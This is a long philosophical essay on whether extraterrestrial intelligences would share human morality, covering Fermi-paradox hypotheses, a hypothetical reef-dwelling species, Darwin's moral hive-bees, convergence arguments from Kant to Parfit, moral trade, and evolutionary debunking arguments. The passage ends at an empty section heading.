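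Universal concern would not guarantee our safety either. Baum (2010) points out in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that the outcome of contact may depend on each side's ethics as well as its strength. In a 2011 paper, Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman compared selfish aliens, who value only their own civilisation, with universalist ones, who value certain things equally wherever they occur. Selfish aliens might attack us, but might also leave us alone or help us if it suited them. Universalist aliens would probably want to help, but might harm us if they thought we threatened other civilisations or were ruining a planet full of other life.

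### What a silent sky implies

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common, we see no sign of it. Two writers have answered by attributing opposite values to aliens. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that old civilisations have become cooperative and content. A study Vallstrom cites found that Hadza hunters of large game succeeded about once in 37 days of hunting in the wet season. A hunter who makes a kill has more meat than he can use, so sharing takes little from him and may later save his life. Vallstrom expects that as societies grow richer, more of their resources will be surplus like this meat, and cooperation will increase.

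The same reasoning is supposed to explain why nobody has colonised the galaxy. In several studies, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each tenfold increase in income adds the same amount of well-being. If that held for a whole civilisation's resources, expanding from one star to 100 billion would add only 11 of these equal steps. A considerate civilisation might not think that gain justified such a large effect on the galaxy.

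Vallstrom extends the argument to AI. Artificial superintelligences might replace old societies, and they would face the same pressure to cooperate if they satisfied the conditions for evolution. An AI that did not reproduce, or that never met others strong enough to matter to it, would face little such pressure.

Even a living species that has more than it needs may lose little by being generous and still have no reason to be. In some of the dictator-game experiments that Vallstrom cites, people even gave away a smaller share as the sum grew. Natural selection also favours having more descendants, and their number need not level off when well-being does. Vallstrom replies that colonists cannot multiply exponentially for long, because each takes up space, and that fast reproduction is often a disadvantage. But he also calculates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could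 reach the whole galaxy in about 500,000 years, so a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to spread across it. If there were 1,000 civilisations and each had a 99 per cent chance of staying modest, the chance that all of them would do so is about 1 in 23,000.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggests a grimmer reason why we have not heard from aliens. *Too Damned Quiet?* supposes that civilisations sometimes compete for habitable planets, which are far apart and hard to find. In this scenario, civilisations that advertise themselves attract predators and die out, while those that stay quiet survive. Even a species with no wish to conquer anyone might destroy a noisy neighbour before it drew attention to the area. Kent also doubts that advanced aliens must have outgrown competition, because their ancestors would have evolved to compete for scarce resources and because conquest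 has not become rare in human history even as technology has made it easier.

Kent acknowledges that a predator attacking a conspicuous planet risks becoming conspicuous itself, so fear of other predators might deter it. He therefore claims only that selection could greatly reduce the number of conspicuous species. The hypothesis is possible, but it requires civilisations to come into contact often enough for selection to work, and there is no evidence of any such contact.

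Both hypotheses predict that we would see no signs of aliens, as does the simpler hypothesis that there are none. The lack of signs is therefore evidence against aliens who expand conspicuously, but we cannot infer from it whether other aliens exist or, if they do, whether they are kind or frightened.

### Estimating the values of distant agents

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a reason from decision theory for wanting to know what aliens value. It supposes that reality is large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but whom we can never meet. If one of them faces the same decision and thinks about it in the same way, our decision to take its values into account is evidence that it will take ours into account. Both sides could then gain from a sort of trade without exchanging any messages. To keep our side of it, we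 would have to estimate what they value.

The only values of a distant agent that matter for this purpose are its preferences about what happens far away from it, including here, since we cannot feed its children or honour its dead. Oesterheld looked for clues to these preferences in how human values evolved and in how people judge societies remote from their own. In psychological studies of imagined future societies, for example, people seemed to care more about whether the inhabitants would be kind than about how capable they would be.

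These clues again come from one species. The estimate also covers only agents who would take part in such a trade, which excludes those who care only about their own hive, since they have nothing to gain from it. Participants must care about distant events and accept an unusual form of reasoning. Oesterheld's approach might therefore be informative about possible trading partners even if it says little about typical aliens.

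### One species in detail

Ruse and Wilson proposed a "comparative ethics" to study the moral systems that might evolve in other intelligent species. To meet Kracher's standard, it would have to start from a species' way of life and work out what selection would favour.

Reefkeepers are a hypothetical intelligent species. Adults release eggs and sperm into the sea, and the larvae drift for months before a few settle on a reef, usually far from their parents. A settled reefkeeper stays in one place for about a century and tends a garden of algae within reach of its arms. It talks by changing the patterns on its skin, which also show when it is alarmed or hurt. Every adult has venom that can kill another adult. Storms destroy some gardens and spare others. Each colony of a few hundred depends on a breakwater that its members must keep repairing.

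The percentages below are judgements, not calculations, and they assume that such a species exists.

| Prediction about reefkeepers | Confidence |
|---|---|
| They give relatives no special treatment. | 95% |
| They feed neighbours who have lost their gardens, and expect the same in return. | 90% |
| They punish members who do not help repair the breakwater. | 75% |
| They see nothing wrong with eating drifting larvae. | 70% |
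| They believe that neighbours should get equal shares. | 55% |
| They feel sympathy for a neighbour in trouble. | 40% |
| They feel obliged to help members of other colonies. | 20% |

The prediction about relatives is the safest. As with any species whose larvae scatter at sea, reefkeepers would seldom have kin nearby to favour.

For the same reasons, reefkeepers would probably eat their own species' larvae. If 10,000 adults contribute equally to the larvae that reach a reef, the chance that a particular larva is one's own is 1 in 5,000, so selection would do little to stop adults from eating it. Adult mussels filter their own species' larvae out of the water. Reefkeepers might still protect young that had settled, because the colony would need them as builders. Their diet, which humans would call infanticide, would follow from how they reproduce and would not show that they were indifferent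 to one another. The main reason to doubt this prediction is that reefkeepers who valued their neighbours might come to see larvae as future neighbours.

Exchange of food is nearly as safe a prediction as the lack of favouritism, because neighbours stay together for decades and suffer losses at different times. If two neighbours expect 100 exchanges, the probability of another round is 0.99, and helping can benefit the giver in the long run as long as the receiver gains at least about 1 per cent more than the giver loses.

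Repairing the breakwater is harder to sustain, because it protects shirkers too. Members of the colony could punish shirkers with little effort by refusing to feed them after a storm, and could use skin patterns to tell each other whom to punish. Competition between colonies would not favour genes for punishing, because the larvae mix and colonies would hardly differ genetically. It could favour customs of punishing, but only if newcomers learned the local customs.

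Reefkeepers are only slightly more likely than not to favour equal shares. Their venom makes bullying dangerous, and they copy their neighbours, as the players do in Alexander and Skyrms's model. But they cannot leave a bad neighbour for a better one, and a rule that gave more to whoever settled first could be just as stable and would be easy to apply.

Sympathy is harder to predict. Alarm would probably spread through a colony, because selection would favour reacting when a neighbour saw danger. Reefkeepers would also meet the conditions under which Heyes thinks animals learn to share feelings, since they can see one another's distress and often face the same storms. If they predicted their neighbours by simulating them, shared feeling might develop into concern in the way "Sympathetic Minds" describes. But they would lack parental care, which is probably how concern began in mammals, and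 no animal on Earth is known to have clearly developed sympathy without it. They might help a starving neighbour every time but feel only an obligation to return past help.

Reefkeepers would feel least obliged to help outsiders. Adults in different colonies could not trade or fight, so selection would favour neither friendship nor hatred between them. Yet every reefkeeper would have come to its colony from elsewhere, as a stranger. If reefkeepers began to reflect on who deserved help, they could not use ancestry to justify excluding anyone.

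The least certain assumption is that reefkeepers could become intelligent. Large brains take a long time to grow, and nobody would feed a young reefkeeper while its brain developed. Octopuses develop their brains without such help, though they learn alone and die young.

Small changes to the species would affect some predictions much more than others. If reefkeepers guarded their eggs and fed their young, favouritism toward offspring would become likely, eating larvae would become much less acceptable, and sympathy would become much more likely than not. Neighbours would still have the same reasons to feed one another after a storm.

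## Whether reasoning would bring different species to the same values

Evolution may give two species different values, but both can then think about those values and argue over them. Humans have abandoned practices their ancestors defended, partly because other humans argued against those practices, and reefkeepers might likewise persuade each other to stop eating larvae. Whether humans and reefkeepers would end up agreeing depends on the issue.

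A treaty requires the least from each species. Both must do better with it than without it, but neither has to care about the other. An impartial morality requires more, since each species must accept that the other's members matter for their own sake, not only as partners or threats. The species might also agree about which things are good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge or the survival of a colony. Impartial people can disagree about this. Two doctors may care equally about every patient and still disagree about whether a drug that brought permanent bliss and ended all curiosity would be good for their patients.

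Darwin's moral hive-bees, who think it a duty to kill their brothers, make a useful test. Suppose that every autumn the workers kill the males that have not mated, because these males eat the winter stores and do no work, and that many of the males approve. (Honeybee workers drive their drones out of the hive for the same reason.)

### What consistency requires

Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds every rational being, not only humans. As a young man he published speculations about the inhabitants of other planets. Much simplified, his argument about morality is that a rational being acts on principles and not just on impulse. A principle gives someone a good reason to act only if it would give the same reason to anyone else in the same position. A rational being should therefore act only on principles it could want everyone to follow. Someone who makes a promise while planning to break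 it fails this test, because promises would be worthless if everyone did the same.

This argument doesn't depend on having a human body or human feelings, so if it works, it works for all reasoners. But it doesn't rule out the hive's killing of its unmated males, because a worker can consistently want every hive to do this, including any hive in which she might have been born male. Kant also held that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means, which would forbid the killing. That rule needs the further premise that each individual's power to reason has a value of its own. Korsgaard has tried to support this premise by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to choose, and can't then deny the value of the same capacity in others. The worker could answer that she values her capacity to choose only as a means of serving the hive.

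The philosopher Peter Singer relies more on argument between members of a group. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he begins with social animals that already help relatives and return favours. Once they can talk, they have to justify their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they have to offer reasons that others could accept, which means giving their own interests no special weight. Somebody can then ask why the group's interests should get special weight, since theirs is only one group among many. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it cannot tell in advance how far they will go.

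This account requires more than intelligence. Members of the species must need to persuade one another, as a ruling caste that simply gave orders would not, and inconsistency must bother them. Even then, a worker among the hive-dwellers, who already puts the hive before herself, might realize that her hive is only one among many and conclude that all hives matter equally. She would then be as impartial as Singer, but between hives rather than individuals. Singer would object that a hive has no feelings and therefore no interests, while a male about to die has both. That is a good reason for her to care about the males if she agrees that feelings are what matter, but consistency alone does not require her to agree.

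Mulgan, in *The ethics of ET*, uses the Kantian idea to answer Fermi's question. Perhaps every civilisation that could visibly transform the galaxy chooses not to. Mulgan thinks this restraint would make sense if any species mastering the universe discovered the same values along the way, and if knowing those values changed its motives. The values could not include maximising happiness, because aliens who did that would fill the galaxy with happy beings and we would notice. So even in this scenario, other species converge on something that many humans would reject. The argument also works only if every lasting civilisation acts on what it learns, whereas Kantians claim only that agents would agree insofar as they are rational.

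### Ideal conditions and the historical record

Derek Parfit hoped that moral disagreement comes mostly from causes that people could correct. His Convergence Claim, in *On What Matters* (2011), predicts that we and others would have similar beliefs about what matters and what we ought to do if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and was free of any distorting influence. Notes on the book, *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* (2013), point out that this is an empirical claim, and that it would be trivial if "distorting influence" just meant whatever leads people to the wrong answer. The phrase has to refer to faults in how people think, such as haste or self-interest.

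That is a problem for agreement between species. A worker's feelings about her brothers come from natural selection. If that origin makes them a distortion, human sympathy is presumably a distortion too, and it is unclear what either species would have left to reason from. If it doesn't make them a distortion, the worker could meet all of Parfit's conditions and still approve of the killings. Agreement is more plausible among humans alone, who start with much the same feelings.

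Parfit also tried to show that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree: Kantianism, consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and contractualism, which asks what principles everyone could accept. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, presents this as a defence of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, against the objection that people disagree too much for moral truths to exist. But humans devised all three theories, and theories that forbid the same acts can still disagree about why they are wrong. If Parfit succeeded, he would have found agreement on an impartial morality without agreement on what is good in itself. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, also grants that some normative questions have no answer.

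In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the stronger claim that having a reason to do something means, roughly, that all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. If so, reasons exist only if all fully rational agents, whatever their species, would want the same things. Smith now says in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that the book was wrong about what makes people's basic desires open to rational criticism. He looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent, which brings him closer to Kant.

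The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history shows that convergence has already begun. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has become more liberal on many issues, turning against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. Huemer argued in 2016 that human genes have changed too little to explain this shift, and that a local culture cannot explain a change in so many cultures at once. He concludes that people are gradually recognising moral truths. If he is right, other intelligent species should tend to become more liberal too.

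William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) offers three other explanations. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave from countries that happened to become powerful. Industrial societies with such values may do better economically. Countries may also conform because they want trade and fear war. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. These explanations depend on human history or on a particular stage of economic development, so they give little reason to expect the same trend on another planet.

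The trend is also weakest for those who cannot speak for themselves. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. If insight drove the trend, it should not depend so much on whether the victims can protest, even if, as Huemer could reply, people see some truths later than others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against inferring too much from present agreement, because people have done so little moral reflection. Two people who leave the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Humans and hive-dwellers would start with different values, so something would have to draw them toward the same ones.

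### Reasoning well from a strange start

David Hume denied that reason could do this. He thought we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but not what to want. In his view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no error of reasoning. Argument can still change what people do by correcting their facts or showing them a better way to reach their ends. If the workers kill males only to save food, learning that there is plenty gives them a reason to stop.

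The philosopher Sharon Street, developing Hume's view, holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values once they have corrected their mistakes. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) shows how much criticism this allows, using the example of a woman who orders bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered. She may know and care, but fail to connect this with her dinner. Or she may never have imagined that a dish her parents always ordered could be wrong. In each case she is mistaken by her own standards, and someone else can point it out.

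But some imaginary people have no such mistakes to correct. An ideally coherent Caligula tortures people for fun, knows all the facts and has no conflicting values. Another imaginary person cares only about counting blades of grass. On Street's view, they are not wrong about what they have reason to do, although the rest of us have every reason to stop Caligula. Hopster replies that they are nothing like real people. The historical Caligula was probably neither well informed nor reflective, and humans share enough evolutionary history for their considered values to overlap a great deal. He quotes Street's remark that a coherent eccentric would resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet". His reply makes the eccentrics less of a threat to agreement among humans, but it gives no reason to expect agreement with species that evolved separately from us.

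Natural selection limits how strange such visitors could be, because a species of Caligulas would struggle to raise young or keep a society together. The hive-dwellers are more worrying, because their values are very different from ours and serve their colonies well.

Parfit thought that some basic desires are irrational however coherent they are. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain the day after. Street answered that the man would seem less irrational if we imagined him in detail. He might have evolved to become detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. Richard Yetter Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this man would not suffer on Tuesdays, so the example has changed. Chappell instead imagines a machine that will give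 the man either the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

Chappell's objection makes it hard to believe that being reasonable requires only coherence. It does less to show that the hive-dwellers are unreasonable, because a male's usefulness is not an arbitrary fact like the day of the week, and they can explain why it matters to them.

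Street also compares being right about an independent moral truth to winning a lottery in which everyone with coherent values, however eccentric, holds a ticket. Chappell replies in *moral lottery* (2011) that lottery tickets have equal chances, whereas we have no reason to think that every coherent set of values is equally likely to be true. That may justify humans in staying confident in their values, but a hive-dweller could say the same about hers, so the reply does not bring them closer to agreement.

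Pain may offer the best chance of agreement between species about what is good or bad in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view on which anyone who has a good experience can notice directly that it is good. If the badness of pain is similar, any species that felt pain could learn from its own experience that pain is bad. It would still have to take Singer's step from its own pain to everyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in the view but don't think anyone should be confident of it.

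Ordinary people do not seem to assume that morality binds all rational beings. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues report six studies of how people think about moral disagreement. Participants tended to answer as though there were one correct view when considering people from their own culture, but less so as the cultures or ways of life became more different from theirs. Some of the imagined disagreements involved extraterrestrials. These findings weaken the argument that only a universal morality fits the way people already think, though they do not show whether aliens would agree with us.

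### When moral concern widens

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell use both reasoning and the conditions in which people reason to explain how people came to accept inclusive moralities, which give moral standing to outsiders, and even animals, that can do nothing for them in return. They argue that selection gave humans a flexible response to outsiders, whereas some writers infer from parochial altruism that human nature keeps moral concern narrow. Signs of danger from outsiders, such as attacks, infections or competition for scarce food, make people suspicious and hostile. Where these signs are rare, people can be more inclusive. Water fleas similarly adjust their bodies to danger, growing defensive spines when they detect the scent of predators.

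Safety makes wider concern possible, but people also have to question the rules they grew up with, notice that their reasons for protecting one group apply to another, and build institutions that put that concern into practice. This concern can narrow again when people feel threatened, whether or not the threat is real. On this account, propaganda that calls a minority vermin or carriers of disease works by giving people false signs of danger.

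The theory fits the fact that persecution often accompanies war and economic collapse, although researchers dispute how much infection itself makes people hostile to outsiders. It also gives another explanation for Huemer's liberal trend, since many countries that became more liberal also became richer and safer.

Much of this depends on human psychology. Any species with language and norms might learn to criticise its norms. But a flexible response to outsiders would evolve only if a species' ancestors sometimes gained by welcoming them and sometimes by keeping them out. Powell told Carroll that no trait is the fittest in every environment, and that even intelligence can be less useful than grazing on an easy food source. If nearly every stranger that approached the hive-dwellers' ancestors came to rob them, selection could have made the hive-dwellers permanently hostile to strangers, even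 when they were safe. Safety might not help the males either, because the workers' reason for killing them is not fear, and the workers would need some other reason to reconsider.

### Trading in place of agreeing

Even if reflection led everyone to the same conclusion, they might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. If moral realism is true, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the moral truth to seem strange to most people, who might ignore it or avoid learning it.

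MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people with different starting points to reach exactly the same values if moral realism is false. Two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. They think AI could correct many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but people might choose AI advisers that reason in different ways.

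They are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. Someone who hates to see a bird in a cage can buy it and set it free. Such trade works best when the two sides care about different things. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The main danger is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her.

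### Negotiating over the surplus males

Humans and hive-dwellers want different enough things that they could trade. Suppose 100 hives each rear 500 males a year. The males compete for 1,000 matings with young queens, and each male can mate only once. Every hive wants its own males to mate as often as possible. On average, ten males from each hive succeed, and the workers kill the other 490.

Humans might first offer food. If a male needs 2 kilograms of sugar to survive the winter, they could give the hive 3 kilograms for each male it spares. But the hive would then gain a kilogram per male, and if rearing one took less than a kilogram, it would have a reason to rear more. It could also threaten to rear and kill thousands unless humans gave it more sugar.

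A limit on the number of males would work better. The table shows how one hive's results depend on what it does and what the other hives do.

| Males this hive rears | Males each other hive rears | Matings for this hive | Males it has left to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 50 | 500 | 1 | 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 500 | 50 | 92 | 408 |

The hives are in an arms race. If they all reared 50 males instead of 500, each would still get ten matings and would save the food that 450 males eat. But a hive that cut its numbers alone would lose nine of its ten matings, and one that secretly kept rearing 500 while the others cut back would get 92. The hives therefore need inspectors they all trust, and humans could fill that role because they aren't competing for matings. Cutting back to 50 males would reduce killings by 92 per cent without changing anyone's values.

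The last 40 males in each hive are a harder problem. Humans could offer to take them in. A worker who killed males only to save food would have no reason to refuse, but one who thought it shameful for a male to outlive his usefulness would have a reason. Humans could remind her that males feel fear and pain, and that she objects to causing her sisters needless pain. If she cares about consistency, she might agree to make the deaths painless and to let any male leave if he wants to.

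She could also point out to the humans that their egg industry kills billions of male chicks a year because they will never lay eggs, and that most people who eat eggs give it little thought. Humans who took their own argument seriously would have to change as well.

Suppose both sides did change, and the only males who still died were willing and felt no pain. Many humans would think good lives had been wasted, while the workers would think those lives were complete. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a visitor to another community knows both what is right in our sense of the word and what is "right" in theirs, but still has to decide which to follow. Humans and hive-dwellers could understand each other perfectly, agree on all the facts, and still disagree about whether to let these males die.

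## What evolutionary contingency implies for moral truth

Three hostile reviews of *The Descent of Man* appeared in the spring of 1871, and Darwin's hive-bees especially distressed the reviewers. An anonymous writer in *The Edinburgh Review* complained that Darwin had reduced the sense of right and wrong to "a series of accidents", and warned that if people accepted this, "the constitution of society would be destroyed". In *The Theological Review*, Frances Cobbe wrote that Darwin's theory made the moral sense a "provincial prejudice" of one little world. Sidgwick's remark about the superior bee came in a reply to her. Mogensen thinks the reviewers disliked any natural explanation of morality, but found Darwin's worse because the bee example implied that our conscience depends on which branch of the animal kingdom we happen to belong to.

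Cobbe and the Edinburgh reviewer predicted that people who believed Darwin would behave badly. Philosophers now worry more about whether such people could still justify their moral beliefs. A belief's origin doesn't make it false, but it can remove the reason for holding it. Someone who discovers that a stage hypnotist taught them the order of the US presidents should stop relying on it until they have checked, even though it may be right. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to our moral beliefs. As Vavova explains in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Sharon Street thinks evolution resembles a careless hypnotist.

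### Street's dilemma and Ruse's accident

Street's "Darwinian dilemma," published in 2006, starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who felt they should look after their children raised more of them, so most people feel the same today. Street then asks moral realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in.

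If there is no relation between selection's influence on our values and independent moral truths, it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had led us to those truths. We could conceivably have valued almost anything. One of Street's examples is the judgement that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If there is a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors left more descendants because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks biologists have a better explanation, since parents who feel obliged to feed their children keep them alive whether or not an independent truth requires it. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what we value, which still allows some things to be right or wrong.

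Hopster distinguishes two arguments by Michael Ruse. In one, Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. He argues that people in both would evolve the same moral beliefs, so there is no need to suppose that objective morality exists. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, replies that we believe in pain because we feel it, not because it explains our beliefs about pain, and that a moral realist can say something similar about wrongness.

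Ruse's other argument, from contingency, is that if moral truth is independent of us, we might have evolved to miss it completely. We might have come to think that we should hate our neighbours when we should love them. Worse, perhaps we really should hate them and have evolved to think we should love them.

If biologists discovered that every intelligent social species was bound to believe in caring for its young and returning favours, Ruse could no longer say that we might easily have evolved to reject these duties. But Street could still ask why beliefs that selection produces everywhere should match an independent truth.

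### The contingency argument in steps

Set out in full, the contingency argument runs as follows:

1. If evolution had gone differently, the species that came to make moral judgements would have had different basic moral beliefs.
2. Evolution could easily have gone differently in this way.
3. That species would have formed its moral beliefs by the same method as we do, relying on evolved feelings and intuitions and reasoning from them.
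4. If moral realism is true, the moral truths would have been the same. Wherever that species contradicted our true beliefs, it would have been wrong.
5. A true belief is knowledge only if the same method could not easily have produced a false one.
6. Therefore, if moral realism is true, our basic moral beliefs are not knowledge, even if they happen to be true.

Premise 5 makes knowledge depend on what philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if the same method could not easily have produced a false belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time forms a true belief, but not a safe one, because they could easily have looked a minute earlier and been wrong.

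It is much harder to say which evolutionary histories are nearby. Hopster suggests counting a history as nearby if it could easily occur in a replay of Gould's tape of life. But what could easily occur depends on when the replay starts. A replay from 100,000 years ago would probably produce people who loved their children and resented cheats, while one from before the ancestors of insects and vertebrates separated might not produce mammals.

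Premise 2 depends on what share of moral species would disagree with us, not on how rare humans are in these replays. Suppose that only ten replays in a million produced a species with moral beliefs. The argument would threaten our basic values if only one of those ten species shared them, but not if all ten did, even if none of the ten looked human. The share that would disagree probably varies from value to value. Returning favours seems likely to be widespread among moral species, while concern for outsiders is much less certain.

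Premise 4 also needs care, because duties can depend on circumstances. If human parents have a duty to feed their babies and reefkeepers do not because they cannot find theirs, the two species do not disagree about parenthood. A realist could even say that intelligent bees would be right to kill their brothers, given how hives work. Two species contradict each other only if they disagree about what anyone should do in the same circumstances.

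### How much evolution explains

Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt that natural selection has shaped moral beliefs as much as debunkers suppose. They criticise the philosopher Richard Joyce, who argues that selection gave humans a special capacity for moral judgement. Joyce thinks this capacity helped them resist short-term temptation, because a person who believes cheating is wrong is less likely to cheat than one who merely thinks it unwise. As evidence, he cites research in which American children as young as three distinguished moral rules from conventions. But other studies have found that this distinction appears much later, sometimes not until the late teens. And in a 1985 study, Indians generally treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventions.

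Levy and Levy raise different problems for Street. Like Huemer, they point out that moral attitudes have changed too quickly for natural selection to explain. Models of kin selection and reciprocity predict how animals behave, not what they believe. Street's examples may also be unrepresentative. Many people think that racism is wrong and that future generations matter, although these beliefs do little to help them reproduce. Few think it permissible to kill their stepchildren, although believing this might well help them reproduce.

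Ruse and Wilson's example of incest has a similar weakness, because even a clear instinct may leave much of a moral rule unexplained. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, points out that the inherited aversion is to sex with people one grew up with, while the taboo forbids sex with siblings, even those raised apart. The aversion also affects only a person's own behaviour, but the taboo applies to everyone. Someone can find oysters disgusting without thinking that nobody should eat them.

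These criticisms weaken Street's starting point more than they weaken the worry about contingency. If culture explains most of our moral beliefs, those beliefs could have turned out differently because of a lost war or a successful preacher. Levy and Levy answer that cultural change may track moral truth better than natural selection does, because people who are good at learning tend to gain influence. But people also gain influence through conquest and inheritance, neither of which requires moral insight.

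### Does a different history show that we are wrong?

Street extends Darwin's example of bees to lions, saying that if we had evolved as lions did, males would feel called upon to kill other males' offspring. Vavova accepts that such examples support the claim that evolution influenced our values, but denies that they give us reason to think our values are mistaken. To find a mistake, we would have to compare the beliefs that evolution favours with the moral truth, which we cannot do without some moral beliefs. For example, evolution may have favoured suspicion of people who look different, but only someone who already thinks racism is wrong can call this an error.

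The debunker therefore has difficulty showing that our moral beliefs are likely to be wrong. If she lets us assume that pain is bad, we can reply that evolution led us to at least one true moral belief. If she allows no moral assumptions, morality could be about anything, so we cannot tell how likely we are to be wrong about it.

A debunker might reply that we at least have no independent evidence that our moral beliefs are true. Vavova answers that we have no independent evidence that our senses are reliable either, because we can only check one sense against another. If we had to give up every belief we could not support independently, we would have to give up the theory of evolution too.

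Vavova's objection is strong against the claim that evolution misled us. It is weaker against the contingency argument, which starts from a conflict between two sets of moral beliefs. If two thermometers in the same room show different temperatures, we can know that at least one is wrong without knowing the temperature. But we would still need some reason to think the other set of moral beliefs is as reliable as ours.

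### Bridges, clocks and thermometers

Bogardus accepts that our moral beliefs could easily have been different but denies that this makes them unsafe. He imagines teenagers who try to blow up a bridge but fail because their matches are wet. A driver who crosses the bridge that evening is safe because it is as sturdy as ever, even though it could easily have been dangerous. Similarly, the fact that evolution could easily have given us faulty moral faculties need not mean that anything is wrong with the ones we have.

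Bogardus also rejects premise 5. Suppose someone correctly reads 8:22 from the most accurate clock in the world. A radioactive sample nearby could have decayed at any moment and frozen the clock at 8:22, so if she had looked slightly earlier or later, she could easily have been wrong. But the sample has not decayed, and the clock is working perfectly. He thinks she obviously knows what time it is.

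Both examples are persuasive partly because we already know that the bridge is sturdy and the clock is accurate, but we cannot check our moral faculties without using them. Bogardus himself thinks a better argument would be based on symmetry instead of safety. If two people's thermometers read 70 and 80 degrees, it is arbitrary for either person to trust their own just because it is theirs. It may be equally arbitrary to trust our moral faculties over others that could easily have evolved, just because ours are the ones that did.

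He thinks this argument should trouble moral realists who are also naturalists, who reject anything supernatural. They would have to give up realism, give up naturalism, or claim that reason gives us direct insight into moral truth, which he thinks fits badly with naturalism.

### Mogensen and the disagreement that never happened

Mogensen also rests his argument on disagreement. He compares our moral outlook to the whale's tail, which is flat only because of the whale's ancestry. He says our moral outlook depends on similarly arbitrary features of our own ancestry, and he calls this dependence "phyletic contingency". He thinks most modern debunkers are wrong to focus on what our moral beliefs were selected for.

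Mogensen explains why such an accident should matter by appealing to what he calls contingency anxiety, the unease people feel on learning that they hold a belief because of something arbitrary, such as where they grew up. In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, identical twins grow up apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet and argue, each realises that she would probably have had the other's religion if she had grown up in the other's home.

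Mogensen argues that if this should make the twins less confident, it is because of how much weight disagreement deserves. He adapts a case from David Christensen in which 18 people split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, but the other 17, all experts at mental arithmetic, say $45. She should doubt her answer. Now suppose that she predicts what the experts will say and uses a mind-changing ray gun to make them agree with her before they do the sum. Nobody disagrees, but she has no more reason to be confident than before. Mogensen concludes that disagreement that is absent only for an arbitrary reason counts as much as actual disagreement. If so, intelligent bees that failed to evolve only by accident should make us doubt our moral views as much as existing bees that disagreed with us.

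Mogensen thinks we cannot discount the bees' intuitions as easily as we discount a biased parent's praise for their child's violin playing, because our own intuitions also depend on ancestry and have no special authority merely because they are ours. Some philosophers, however, think it can be reasonable to keep a belief when equally competent people disagree. They could accept everything Mogensen says about the whale's tail and still keep their moral beliefs.

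*Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (Klenk 2018) rejects Mogensen's conclusion, even while assuming that people should become less confident when others who are equally likely to be right disagree. Klenk argues that in histories close to ours, people would share our basic beliefs, such as that pain is usually bad. In distant histories, other beings might reject these beliefs, but they would have different intuitions and so different evidence. If they rejected only some of our basic moral beliefs, only those would be in doubt, and if they rejected all of them, we would have no reason to think them as likely as we are to be right.

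Klenk counts an evolutionary history as close to ours only if its people resemble human societies that anthropologists have described, which makes moral agreement in close histories almost inevitable. Vavova makes the more useful point that disagreement is more troubling when the two sides have more in common. Someone who shares nearly all our moral views but disagrees about abortion gives us more reason to reconsider than a psychopath does.

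The hive-dwellers who kill their surplus males are more like that first person, because they agree with us that needless pain is bad and that individuals owe something to their community. Their disagreement therefore casts some doubt on our belief that a male's life matters even when he is no longer useful, but not on most of our morality. This conclusion is narrower than Ruse's, but it still concerns a belief that many humans regard as fundamental.

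### Why an answer to one argument can help the other

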